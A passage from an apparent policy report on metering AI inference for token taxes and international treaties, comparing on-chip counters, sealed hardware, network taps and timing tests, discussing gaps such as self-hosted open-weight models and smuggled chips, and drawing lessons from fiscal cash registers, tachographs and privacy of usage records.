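Cankaya and colleagues also estimate the cost of storage. The 100,000 chips generate 200 million tokens per second, and in the worst case the provider sends each token in its own message of about 200 bytes. A year of this traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They put the provider's storage at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most of the data is message overhead. The text alone, at four bytes per token, would need about 25 petabytes, or roughly €450,000 worth of drives. One hash per message would add 200 petabytes for the verifier to store, or about €3.6 million at the same price.

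### Timing an ordinary chip from outside

All three designs require special equipment or a chipmaker's cooperation. Monfared and colleagues investigated what an outsider can learn when neither is available and the owner may have tampered with both the server and the AI chip. A computer that the authority controls sends the chip a problem and measures how long it takes to return the correct answer. A chip busy with other work should take longer than an idle one.

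They propose four tests:

- **Searching for a hash.** The chip tries many inputs until one produces a hash below a set value, which occupies a large part of the chip at once.
- **A chain of calculations.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so the owner can't finish sooner by using more processors.
- **Multiplying large matrices.** This uses the same specialised circuits that do most of the work in a language model.
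- **A memory test.** The chip has to keep a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable times the authority asks for a calculation that uses many scattered parts of this block.

The memory test relies on the difference in speed between the chip's own memory and the rest of the server. An H100 can read its own memory at about 3,000 gigabytes per second, but data from elsewhere in the server arrives at no more than about 128 gigabytes per second. Reading a full 10-gigabyte block takes about 3 milliseconds if the block is still in the chip's memory and 78 milliseconds if the owner has moved it to make room for something else. But reserving 10 gigabytes would use an eighth of the chip's memory.

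#### What the measurements showed

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash search on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre chip from 2018, while the chip also ran language models of different sizes. TinyLlama, which used about 2 gigabytes of memory, slowed the search moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 gigabytes, slowed it more. The time for a single search varied widely, following an exponential distribution, because the chip might find a suitable input early or late. Times for the chain of calculations were much more consistent.

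This variation limits how precise the hash search can be. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the authority has to average the times of many searches. With 300 searches, the number used in each condition of the experiment, and a 1% false-alarm rate, an authority could detect a slowdown of about 25% with 95% reliability. Detecting a 10% slowdown equally reliably would take about 1,700 searches. These figures assume that the authority knows exactly how fast an idle chip is and that the network adds no variation.

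Monfared and colleagues describe the readings as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy but doesn't show whether it is producing tokens, training a model or running a weather simulation. The method seems most useful for checking a claim that chips are idle.

A provider could still send the problems to a different chip. To make this harder, the researchers use tiny rounding differences characteristic of each chip model. These differences can reveal that an answer came from another model, but not that it came from an identical spare. An authority could address this by testing all the declared chips at once, so the owner would need a free spare for each busy chip.

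The method needs no new hardware, but the tests use electricity and computing time. If the tests took up 1% of the time in a cluster of 4,000 chips, the owner would lose computing time equivalent to 40 chips.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's two surveys rate each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. Several of these ratings are relevant to meters.

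| Mechanism | April 2026 survey of hardware | September 2026 survey of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Deployable | Deployable |
| Attestation by a TEE | Requires R&D | Near-term |
| Operation counter on the chip | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| Hardware certificate for each output | Not rated | Requires R&D |
| Power readings | Deployable for detecting large sites | Speculative for single requests |

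The two ratings for TEEs differ because they measure different things. The April survey rates TEEs that would be secure enough for a regulator to depend on. The September survey says it uses the same scale, but it rates whether the underlying technology is available and how long providers would need to build it into their services. "Near-term" means two to three years, and "requires R&D" means five to ten. The April rating is the better guide for a compulsory meter, which has to work even if its owner resists it.

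Ansari assigned the ratings alone, from published research and company documentation. For the September survey, a second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one level more cautious on the other two, neither of which concerns metering. Ansari reports a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, of 0.74 with partial credit for near misses. Without partial credit, the kappa is 0.53. Because seven mechanisms are a small sample and the April ratings had no such check, the ratings are best read as one informed engineer's opinion.

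In the September survey, Ansari also rates each mechanism against attackers at three levels of capability and in four roles: the model's developer, the company or state that runs it, its users, and people who retrain it. None of the twenty mechanisms is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Seventeen are rated inadequate, because such a state can use its own machines and avoid the commercial platforms on which the mechanisms depend. The other three, TEE attestation, signatures on a model's tool calls and limits on the rate of use, are rated as offering partial protection. The rating for rate limits seems generous, because a state with its own data centres does not need anyone's permission to send more requests.

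Token accounting alone does not get an adequate rating against any dishonest operator, even the least skilled. TEE attestation gets an adequate rating against a moderately capable operator, assuming providers start to offer it, but not against a less capable one, who could hardly do more damage. This inconsistency is another reason not to rely too heavily on any single rating.

The twenty mechanisms don't include network taps or FlexHEG devices, so the finding about states doesn't rule them out. According to the April survey, FlexHEG is well suited to treaties but years away.

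### The four designs compared

A counter in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is the most practical of the four options for taxing companies, because the hardware exists and the counter can include hidden reasoning tokens. A company would risk a great deal by breaking into its own servers to save 2% or 3% in tax. For a treaty between rivals, taps look more promising than a counter that depends on one country's chipmakers, if inspectors can watch the building and check what the chips inside are doing.

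| | Counter in a TEE | Sealed box (FlexHEG) | Network taps | Timing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it sits** | In the server's CPU and AI chip | Beside the AI chip, in a sealed enclosure | On every cable out of the data centre | On a computer outside the server |
| **What it sees** | Prompts, reasoning and answers | Data entering and leaving the chip, and possibly its memory | Prompts and answers, but not reasoning or internal work | How quickly the chip responds |
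| **What it records** | Token counts, in a signed log | Operations per chip, in a signed certificate | Hashes of traffic, for later checks | Response times |
| **Whom one must trust** | The chipmakers and the meter's programmers | The published design, the factory checks and the enclosure | Whoever watches the building for other connections | Nobody at the data centre, but the owner may use spare chips |
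| **What exists** | TEEs in current chips, but not in large providers' ordinary model services | A power-measuring prototype and sealed modules for other uses | A simulation at 39 megabits per second | Tests on single chips |
| **Cost** | Mostly software, plus some delay | $10–100 million to develop, with a target of 1–5% extra per data centre | A few engineers for a few months for a demonstration, and up to €22.5 million for a year's storage at 100,000 chips | No new hardware, but some computing time and power |

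## Whether a meter would cover all AI use

Even a tamper-proof meter counts only the inference that passes through it. People can run AI on their own machines, buy it from abroad, or use chips that no authority knows about. AI companies also use their own models internally, without selling anything.

### Open-weight models on a company's own servers

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers buys no tokens, so there is no invoice or outside record of its usage. Irwin and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of their token tax, because their audits depend on a compute provider acting as an intermediary between the company and the government.

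A meter could still cover some use of open-weight models. Fireworks, for example, runs them for paying customers, and a meter could count its tokens as it would any other provider's. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put its volume at more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The two figures are from different dates and rest on the companies' own announcements, so the comparison is a poor guide to market share. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled almost half of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of April, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual, so that figure is no better a guide. Neither source covers the use of self-hosted models, which a tax office would need to know.

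By a rough estimate, a firm with one AI server would owe about $7,000 a year under the Casar bill, and an inspection could easily cost more than that. The estimate assumes that the server has eight H100 chips running the 70-billion-parameter model from the compute accounting example at 10% utilisation. It would then process about 975 million tokens a day, taxed at 2% of an assumed market price of $1 per million. A bank with a thousand such servers would owe about $7 million a year, enough to justify an inspection.

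How much use could move to a company's own servers depends partly on how good free open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

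Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found an average of just under five months across 18 benchmarks. Dborin also showed how fragile a single index can be. A trend line through one of them had the gap closing completely on 3 December, the day on which Raschka measured three months. (Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and Dborin's company sells AI services, but their figures are close to Raschka's.)

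These lags measure how far open-weight models trail what companies have released, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The figures mean that within half a year, an unmetered model will probably be able to do anything a metered one can do today. According to Mozilla, both kinds are already good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

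### Personal computers and phones

The best open-weight models don't fit on ordinary computers. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, so even compressed to 4 bits each, they need about 500 gigabytes, the memory of at least seven H100s. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on an expensive graphics card. One with 4 billion needs 2 gigabytes and fits on a phone.

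People run AI models on their own devices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on home computers. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. Because no request leaves the phone, a network meter would record nothing.

The tax at stake is tiny. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory once. A graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second can therefore generate at most about 67 tokens per second with the 15-gigabyte model, or 240,000 in an hour. At $1 per million tokens, the 2% tax on that hour would be about half a cent. A government that put meters in people's laptops to collect this tax would be spying on them and spending more than it collected.

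Small devices matter more for rules that ban particular uses of AI, because a single answer may cause the harm. Meters are a weak remedy there too, because hundreds of millions of existing devices don't have them.

### Inference bought abroad

In most countries, the AI people use normally runs in data centres abroad. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. A government anywhere else could meter every public cloud data centre on its territory and record almost none of its citizens' AI use.

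A tax at the point of sale deals with much of this, because it follows the customer's billing address. It works less well inside a multinational, where a subsidiary in one country can buy tokens that employees in another use. Ansari describes a request that comes from one country, goes to a provider headquartered in a second and runs in a data centre in a third, on chips from a fourth. A regulator has authority over a foreign provider only if the provider sells or operates in the regulator's territory.

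Remote use is a bigger difficulty for treaties and export controls. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews, relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, put China's use of foreign cloud chips at the equivalent of a million H100s that year, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers that it meant to rent to Chinese firms such as Alibaba, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). An inspector who visited only data centres in China would have missed the servers that stayed abroad.

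### Smuggled and undeclared chips

Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China are based on different kinds of evidence. CNAS (2025) counted sales listings on Chinese websites. The research group Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations for *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its researcher Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman used data from their own consultancy, SemiAnalysis, in *No Red Flags* (2026).

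| Source | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024 | 132 listings, which CNAS itself calls "patchy and likely unreliable" |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Leaves out smuggling that nobody detected |
| Epoch AI, total | 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000 | The top of the range is over five times the bottom |
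| Juniewicz | $3.2 billion more in servers arriving in China from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending, 2024–25 | Indirect, since customs records can disagree for other reasons |
| Nanos and colleagues | Chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts | A commercial firm's own data |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them, which is within Epoch AI's range. This somewhat supports the higher estimates, though the consultancy's total covers a later date and the mix of chips is unknown.

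Epoch AI says the median estimate for smuggled chips would be about a third of China's computing power. Its other figures imply that China got roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, so the full range is from about a fifth of the total to more than half. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half.

The Chinese government may know about a chip that was smuggled past American customs. Its tax authorities could meter the chip like any other, and China could declare it under a treaty. But hundreds of thousands of chips can change hands without the exporting country knowing where they went, so a treaty's inspectors would have to start from a list missing that many chips.

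### What AI companies use themselves

AI companies also use their own models internally to write code, test new models and do research. A tax at the point of sale misses this internal use because nothing is sold. People outside the companies don't know how much of it there is.

Under the Casar bill, internal use would have a limited effect on a company's tax, even if the law counts all tokens processed and not only those sold. At the starting rates, the tax is based on revenue until the company's tokens are worth one and a half times that revenue. A company that sells at market price would therefore owe more only if its internal use were worth more than half its sales.

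For a safety agreement, a company's internal use of AI may matter most, because the company can use its best model to build a stronger one before anyone outside has seen either. Ansari cites Pistillo, who concludes that the EU's AI Act applies to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions. But nobody has worked out what this requires of a company each time it runs a model. A meter in the data centre would count internal requests as well as customers', which is an advantage over a tax on invoices.

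### Registers and duties on data centres

For self-hosted models, Irwin and colleagues would start with an international register of advanced chips, an idea they take from Sastry and colleagues. Sellers would report who bought each chip, and owners would report resales. A tax office could use the register to find firms to ask about self-hosted AI, and could work out from each firm's chip count an upper limit on the tokens it could have produced.

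A register would not show what the chips are used for, since a weather service and an insurer with an automated claims department might own the same kind of server. Irwin and colleagues accept that the authority would also need a way to find out which companies use AI in place of workers. A new register would miss chips sold before it began unless owners had to declare them, and owners with something to hide are the least likely to declare them.

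Duties on data-centre owners would cover rented machines and, if the law included them, machines that a company owns and uses itself. The owner of rented machines is a separate firm that can check the customer's figures, but a company running a model on its own machines would be reporting on itself. Ansari points out that these duties would not apply to a model running on the user's laptop, because there is no data-centre owner.

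Finding a secret data centre takes other methods. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about the site is willing to talk. A site with thousands of chips needs many staff and a large power supply, so it is much easier to find than a few dozen chips in an office.

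### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in 2025, is close to becoming law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists it among three export-control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, after the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include them. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text came out on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote on it that week. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on it. The year before, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

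The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department can choose between several methods, including periodic inspection, and the checks must be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The objection is sensible, but random visits would address it.

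Another option is to locate the chip by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres from the server. Network detours make a chip appear further away than it is, but no chip can appear closer than it is.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

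Location checks would make new smuggling harder, but they would do little about chips already in China, and they don't count tokens. A chip can also be where its licence allows while a customer in another country uses it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill would separately make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The government would learn from those licences who is renting the chips, but not how much work the chips do.

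### Taxing the buyer and exempting small users

If a foreign provider doesn't pay the tax, a government can make the customer pay it instead. Many VAT systems already do this when a business buys services from abroad. It works because the business keeps accounts and wants to deduct the cost, which means showing the tax office the bill. Private customers have no such reason to report a chatbot subscription, and few would do so voluntarily. This is a problem for the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, which exempts business customers and taxes only private ones.

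A buyer's tax also fails for self-hosted models, because no one buys tokens. The authority could tax the servers instead, but that would tax capacity rather than use, so a firm whose chips were idle half the time would pay as much as one that used the same chips constantly.

Some proposals deliberately exclude AI use below a threshold. Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI companies with revenue above a set level, to protect small domestic firms, and Baker and colleagues limit their treaty checks to work on thousands of chips. The tax loses little revenue from this exemption as long as most sales go through a few large companies. A treaty threshold needs a rule for adding up an owner's sites, because fifty sites with 500 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 25,000. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a verifier must rule out large scattered collections of chips as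 well as hidden data centres.

### When hardware controls can replace inference controls

Ansari's "conditional substitution principle" describes when a regulator can choose between inference-level and hardware-level controls. Ansari finds hardware-level counterparts for twelve of the twenty inference mechanisms. In nine of these pairs, the two controls do the same job at different stages. For example, usage records for each request are paired with a cloud company's billing records, and limits on the rate of requests are paired with slowing down the chip.

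According to the principle, controlling only training gives about the same coverage as controlling only inference if two conditions hold:

- The activity that the regulator cares about happens mostly at the stage it controls.
- Companies can replace training with inference, or inference with training, only to a limited extent.

Ord's exchange rate implies that extra inference can make up for less training. If it can, the second condition fails, because a regulator that looked only at training would miss the gain from inference. If the regulator looked only at inference, it could miss a company that fine-tuned its model to do the same task with less inference.

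When either condition fails, Ansari puts more weight on three mechanisms that depend on evidence from the chips: monitoring inference that is spread over several sites, certifying outputs in hardware, and keeping inference within a country's borders. Training and inference both need chips, so a company that shifts work from one to the other still uses hardware that a regulator could monitor.

This principle is a useful way to think about the problem, but Ansari supports it with argument rather than measurement and gives no figure for how much substitution is too much. For a token tax, the first condition never holds, because a model's training records don't include how often people use it. With a self-hosted model, somebody else did the training, perhaps in another country. Hardware controls would help only if the owner's chips had them, and phones, older servers and smuggled chips mostly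 would not. The principle also does not apply to inference controls that have no hardware counterpart, such as counting reasoning tokens. Hardware controls could therefore replace a token meter for measuring how much computation a site did, but not for counting the tokens a customer should pay tax on.

### How much coverage is enough

Partial coverage is often good enough for raising revenue. Suppose a country's AI use is worth $100 billion and a 3% tax reaches 80% of it. The government collects $2.4 billion instead of $3 billion. It could make up the difference by raising the rate to 3.75%. Even if the higher rate drove away $5 billion of the taxed use, the government would still collect about $2.8 billion.

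Fairness is a harder problem than the lost revenue. If two insurers use AI for the same work but one hosts its own model, only the other pays. Even a gap that is tolerable in the first year could grow as open-weight models improve, so the government would need to keep estimating its size.

The same 80% coverage could be worthless for a treaty that limits training. A tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate, or 66,000 H100-equivalents, could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in less than two days if the chips worked together at the speed assumed in the compute accounting example. Partial coverage works better for a cap on a country's total use, since phones and small offices add little to it. Partial coverage is therefore enough for most taxes and for some treaties, depending on whether the unmetered use is scattered among small users or concentrated in a few large sites.

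### Whether metering would push use elsewhere

A low tax alone would probably cause few customers to switch. A 3% tax would raise the price of a million output tokens from $20 to $20.60. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. Customers who turn down a 40% saving are unlikely to leave over 3%, and a company that rents out open-weight models would have to charge the tax too. To avoid it, a customer would need its own servers and people to run them. That could be worthwhile for a firm that spends $100 million a year on tokens, particularly at the 10% rate in the earlier examples, where it would avoid up to $10 million a year in tax.

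Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people to use AI where nobody can check it. The evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Suspicion is weak evidence, and both examples concern bans rather than metering. Anyone who pays can still use a metered model, so people should have less reason to go elsewhere. Gomes also expects more people to stay with monitored services if governments subsidise access to them.

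People who want to use AI for something a safety rule forbids have a much stronger reason to leave metered services, and price hardly matters to them. If there are 100 such users in a million and all of them switch to their own machines, the national token count barely changes, but the meter no longer records anyone the rule was meant to stop.

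## What earlier compulsory meters show

Nobody has yet tested an inference meter on a company legally required to run one. But governments have long required meters in shops, restaurants and lorries, whose owners have reasons to cheat. The device most similar to a token meter is the fiscal cash register, which stores or signs a record of each sale for the tax office.

### Sweden's control units

Since January 2010, most Swedish businesses that take cash or cards from customers have had to use a certified cash register, report it to the Tax Agency and offer a receipt for every sale. The agency's rules require a control unit that reads the register's entries, generates a code and keeps the data for at least five years.

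Businesses reported their first cash registers in different months, so researchers could separate the effect of the register from that of the season or the economy. According to the Swedish Tax Agency's *Requirement of cash registers* (2013), turnover reported by 19,781 companies with monthly VAT returns rose by an average of 5.2% in the month after they reported a register. Restaurants declared about 4% more and hairdressers about 3% more, while food shops showed no clear change.

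The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The agency could not measure it statistically, but judged from graphs that reported turnover would stay at least 1% higher. It applied that 1% to the companies' total turnover of SEK 750 billion and estimated that this would bring in about SEK 3 billion in extra tax a year. The estimates behind this figure are averages that apparently give a hairdresser the same weight as a supermarket chain, so the extra tax would be smaller if large companies had cheated less than small ones.

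Engström, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of electronic cash registers on reported revenue*, found a less encouraging result, although Engström had also done the statistics for the agency. According to Jönköping University's *Cash register law crashed* (2024), they found a rise of about 4% that disappeared within a few months. They think businesses found other ways to hide income. The agency's report suggests that some of the decline may have come from businesses that raised their prices and lost customers after they started paying tax on all their sales.

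The agency also made about 50,000 visits in 2010 to check that businesses had proper registers, so some owners may have reacted to the inspectors rather than to the device.

A certified register's control unit can record only the sales that staff enter. In late 2012, inspectors visited about 900 randomly chosen companies with certified registers, where they counted customers or bought something themselves. Staff had failed to register 339 of the 3,892 purchases with usable data, or almost 9%. The rate was 14.5% at hairdressers. The 9% isn't a national average, because three-quarters of the purchases were in restaurants.

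The median company paid SEK 16,000 for its equipment. If all 74,000 companies with registers paid that much, the total was about SEK 1.2 billion, less than half of the agency's estimate of one year's gain. If Engström and colleagues are right, the only gain was the extra tax from the first few months.

### Quebec's sealed boxes

Quebec's tax agency, Revenu Québec, had known since 1996 that restaurants were using "zappers", programs that hide sales recorded in a cash register. According to its report *Facturation obligatoire dans le secteur de la restauration* (2013), evasion remained high despite detection tools, new laws and more audits. So in 2010 and 2011 the agency made restaurants install a sealed box between the register and the receipt printer. The box recorded each bill, and the restaurant sent the agency a summary every month.

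Buying and installing a box costs about C$2,000, and the province set aside C$83 million to help restaurants pay, according to Revenu Québec. An owner who opens the box or doesn't report a broken seal risks a fine of C$300 to C$100,000, and in some cases up to six months in prison.

Revenu Québec's *Analyse d'impact réglementaire* (2022) puts the tax recovered since 2010 at C$2.6 billion, or a little over C$200 million a year. Before the reform, the agency estimated that it was losing C$420 million a year in restaurants and C$76 million in bars, which joined the scheme in 2016. Even on the official figures, roughly half of the losses may remain.

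Those figures come from the agency itself. Marceau (2015) looked for the effect in public data in *Impact de l'implantation du module d'enregistrement des ventes*, a master's thesis written while working for the agency. The output of hotels and restaurants showed no statistically significant rise compared with three other groups of industries. Simpler before-and-after models gave increases of 8% to 9%, but such models can't separate the effect of the box from other changes after 2011. The data were imprecise and combined restaurants with hotels, so Marceau could easily have missed a real effect.

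Québec, like Sweden, introduced the device together with inspections. Revenu Québec's *Augmentation de l'autocotisation de 160 M$* (2013) reports that restaurants declared C$160 million more tax in the first year, when the agency also made 15,956 inspections. Neither government tried the device without inspections, so nobody knows how much it would have achieved alone.

One restaurant got around the box without opening it by running a second billing system alongside it. The second system printed bills that looked like the official ones and handled more than 20,000 transactions in almost three years. An inspector discovered the scheme by eating there, according to Revenu Québec.

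The boxes also had no internet connection, so the agency found them hard to update, and they didn't work with online ordering and payment. Their security certificates were due to expire in August 2025. From then on, about 32,000 of the 41,000 boxes would not have restarted after a power cut. The agency decided to replace them with certified sales software that sends each transaction to a cloud service.

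Under the new system, customers can scan a code on the bill to see its summary online. Each scan also sends the summary to the agency, which can compare it with what the restaurant reported. This would make a second billing system riskier to run, because any customer who scanned a forged bill could expose it.

### Germany's signed sales

German businesses with electronic tills must fit a certified security device to protect the sales records, give customers receipts and register their tills with the tax office, according to DIHK (2025), the association of chambers of commerce. *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung* describes a 2021 risk analysis in which the IT security industry's association ranked sales that staff never enter as by far the most damaging form of cheating. Compulsory receipts reduce this risk but don't remove it, and the federal office that sets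 the technical standards acknowledged in 2020 that technology couldn't prevent unentered sales.

That leaves inspections. Legislators wanted tax offices to check 2.4% of the businesses each year, or an average of one visit every 42 years. The Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023) reports that Saxony clearly missed even this target. The state used about 32 specialist inspectors, although another 667 tax auditors had the skills to help.

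The official cost estimate assumed 2.1 million tills with upkeep of €50 each, or roughly €106 million a year, according to HDE and other associations' *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung des Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Manipulationen an digitalen Grundaufzeichnungen* (2025). The crafts association ZDH says that businesses pay much more. In its *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung des Kassengesetz* (2025), ZDH also asks the authorities to estimate how much tax is lost through till fraud and how much the law has reduced that loss. ZDH represents businesses that have to buy the devices, but its request is reasonable for a law that costs over €100 million a year.

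A German business can also avoid the device legally by keeping its cash in an open box, because the rules apply only to electronic tills. A draft law, the *Referentenentwurf Kassenpflicht* (2026), would make electronic tills compulsory for businesses with turnover above €100,000. A token tax that applied only to companies selling tokens would leave a similar gap for self-hosted models.

### Magnets on lorries

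A tachograph records when a lorry driver drives and rests, so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. In the EU, new lorries have had digital tachographs since 2006. The device gets its readings from a sensor on the gearbox. Some drivers found that a magnet on the sensor made a moving lorry appear parked, so the tachograph securely stored a false rest period.

Regulators responded by adding a second measurement. Since 2012, new tachographs have had to check the gearbox sensor's readings against an independent source of motion data and record any conflict. The "smart" models that followed in 2019 also store the lorry's satellite position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Inspectors can read warnings of faults or tampering by radio as the lorry passes. They may use a warning to decide which lorries to stop, but EU law doesn't allow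 automatic fines based on it.

It is hard to say how well this has worked. Inspectors tend to stop lorries they already suspect, which raises the share of manipulated devices they find, and they miss well-hidden manipulations. Sweden's random visits are therefore better evidence.

The AI equivalent of the magnet would be to send only some of the requests through a genuine token counter. Compute accounting could serve as the second measurement, though it would be less conclusive than a second motion sensor on a lorry.

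### Banks, doctors and pilots

Ansari also looks for lessons in how banks monitor transactions and how people report drug side effects and aviation safety problems. These systems depend on someone deciding to report an event, so they are closer to rules on AI incidents than to a token meter.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a payment to stay below that limit. An AI law with an exemption for small users would need a similar rule against splitting use between accounts. Banks must also report suspicious activity. Because they risk penalties for missing something, they tend to report too much, and investigators have to find the useful reports among the rest.

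Doctors in many countries report drug side effects voluntarily, and Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% went unreported. Even complete reports wouldn't show how risky a drug was unless someone also knew how many people had taken it. A usage meter could supply the equivalent number for AI. Fifty reports of a dangerous answer would suggest a much higher risk per request for a model that handles a thousand requests a day than for one that handles a billion.

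American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and doing so promptly usually protects them from a penalty. A similar system for AI metering would suit accidental faults better than deliberate evasion, because pilots have their own reasons to want safer flights, while a company that hides tokens from the tax office has no comparable interest in accurate metering. A provider that could report a bug without punishment would have less reason to conceal it, and a treaty inspector would have fewer unexplained errors to investigate.

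### What carries over to AI

An authority could send test requests from its own accounts, just as the inspector ate at the restaurant, and software could do it in minutes. If a provider left out 9% of requests at random, as Swedish businesses did with purchases, 32 tests would have a 95% chance of revealing it. The accounts would have to look ordinary, because a provider that recognised the tests could record them all correctly, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cleaned up their exhaust when they detected an emissions test.

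Receipts should also work better for some AI sales than for haircuts. A company that buys tokens keeps the invoice for its own accounts, and the provider could give it a signed receipt to check against the authority's log. But a customer with a flat monthly subscription has little reason to check a receipt, and receipts can't help monitor hidden reasoning or internal use.

A shortage of inspectors like Germany's would be much less of a problem for AI metering, because a handful of companies sell most of the tokens and a tax office could keep a permanent team at each. Large fines would also be easier to justify. Sweden's fines are too low to deter everyone, according to Jönköping University.

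The cash-register evidence is also less relevant because AI inference has few sellers. Almost four-fifths of the Swedish companies with registers had fewer than ten employees. The agency exempted nearly 5,000 companies that could give it reliable records in another way, mainly large ones with good internal controls. A large AI provider is more like those exempt companies than the small businesses that used registers. If the goal is to tax inference, Sweden's example therefore supports auditing the provider's existing records before requiring a device.

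In Ethiopia, sales registration machines raised VAT revenue by at least 48% and income tax by at least 12%, according to *Can ICTs increase tax compliance?*. Businesses also changed the costs they reported, which offset some of the potential gain. A tax on AI revenue, such as the 3% tax in Casar's bill, would avoid this loss because it allows no deduction for costs.

Certifying AI meters would be harder than certifying tills. Quebec's box went through three versions in nine years and still became obsolete, while an AI provider may change the software that runs its models every week. An authority that had to approve each change would either delay the provider or fall behind. It would do better to certify a small, separate counter that rarely needs to change, and to plan from the start how to replace its keys.

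The law would also have to specify who is responsible when one company sells through another. A Quebec restaurant argued that the delivery platform DoorDash had to issue the official bill. The court rejected this because the law places the duty on the restaurant, Canadian Lawyer reports. A model provider and the cloud company that resells its tokens could have the same dispute over much larger sums.

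A restaurant also has to cook where its customers are, so an inspector knows which building to visit. But an AI provider can move a request within seconds to a data centre abroad, where a sealed meter at home can't record it.

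## What usage records reveal and who may see them

A record of AI use can reveal a lot about the customer, because people write about illnesses, legal trouble and unreleased products in their prompts. How much an outsider could learn depends on how detailed a record the law requires.

### Five levels of detail

| Record | What it could be used for | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Economic statistics, or a cap on a country's use | Almost nothing about people, but sometimes a large company's share |
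| Total per provider | A token tax, or a cap on each company | The provider's approximate sales and growth |
| Total per customer | A tax that buyers pay, exemptions for small users, limits on each user | How much a person or firm relies on AI, and when that changes |
| Time and token counts of each request | Audits by sampling, compute accounting | Working hours and habits, and sometimes the subject |
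| Full prompts and answers | Recomputation, rules against particular uses | Everything the customer and the model wrote |

Even a national total can reveal how many tokens a company handled if the market has few sellers. If two providers handle all of a country's tokens and the published total is 100 trillion a month, a provider that handled 60 trillion can work out that its rival handled 40 trillion. For this reason, statistical agencies often withhold figures that come from only a few firms.

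A rival who saw a provider's total token count could multiply it by published prices to estimate revenue. If the report listed internal use separately, a sudden jump might reveal a large project months before its release. Totals per customer are sensitive for the customers too. If a law firm's use tripled in the weeks before its client announced a takeover, somebody watching the totals could guess that a deal was coming and trade on it.

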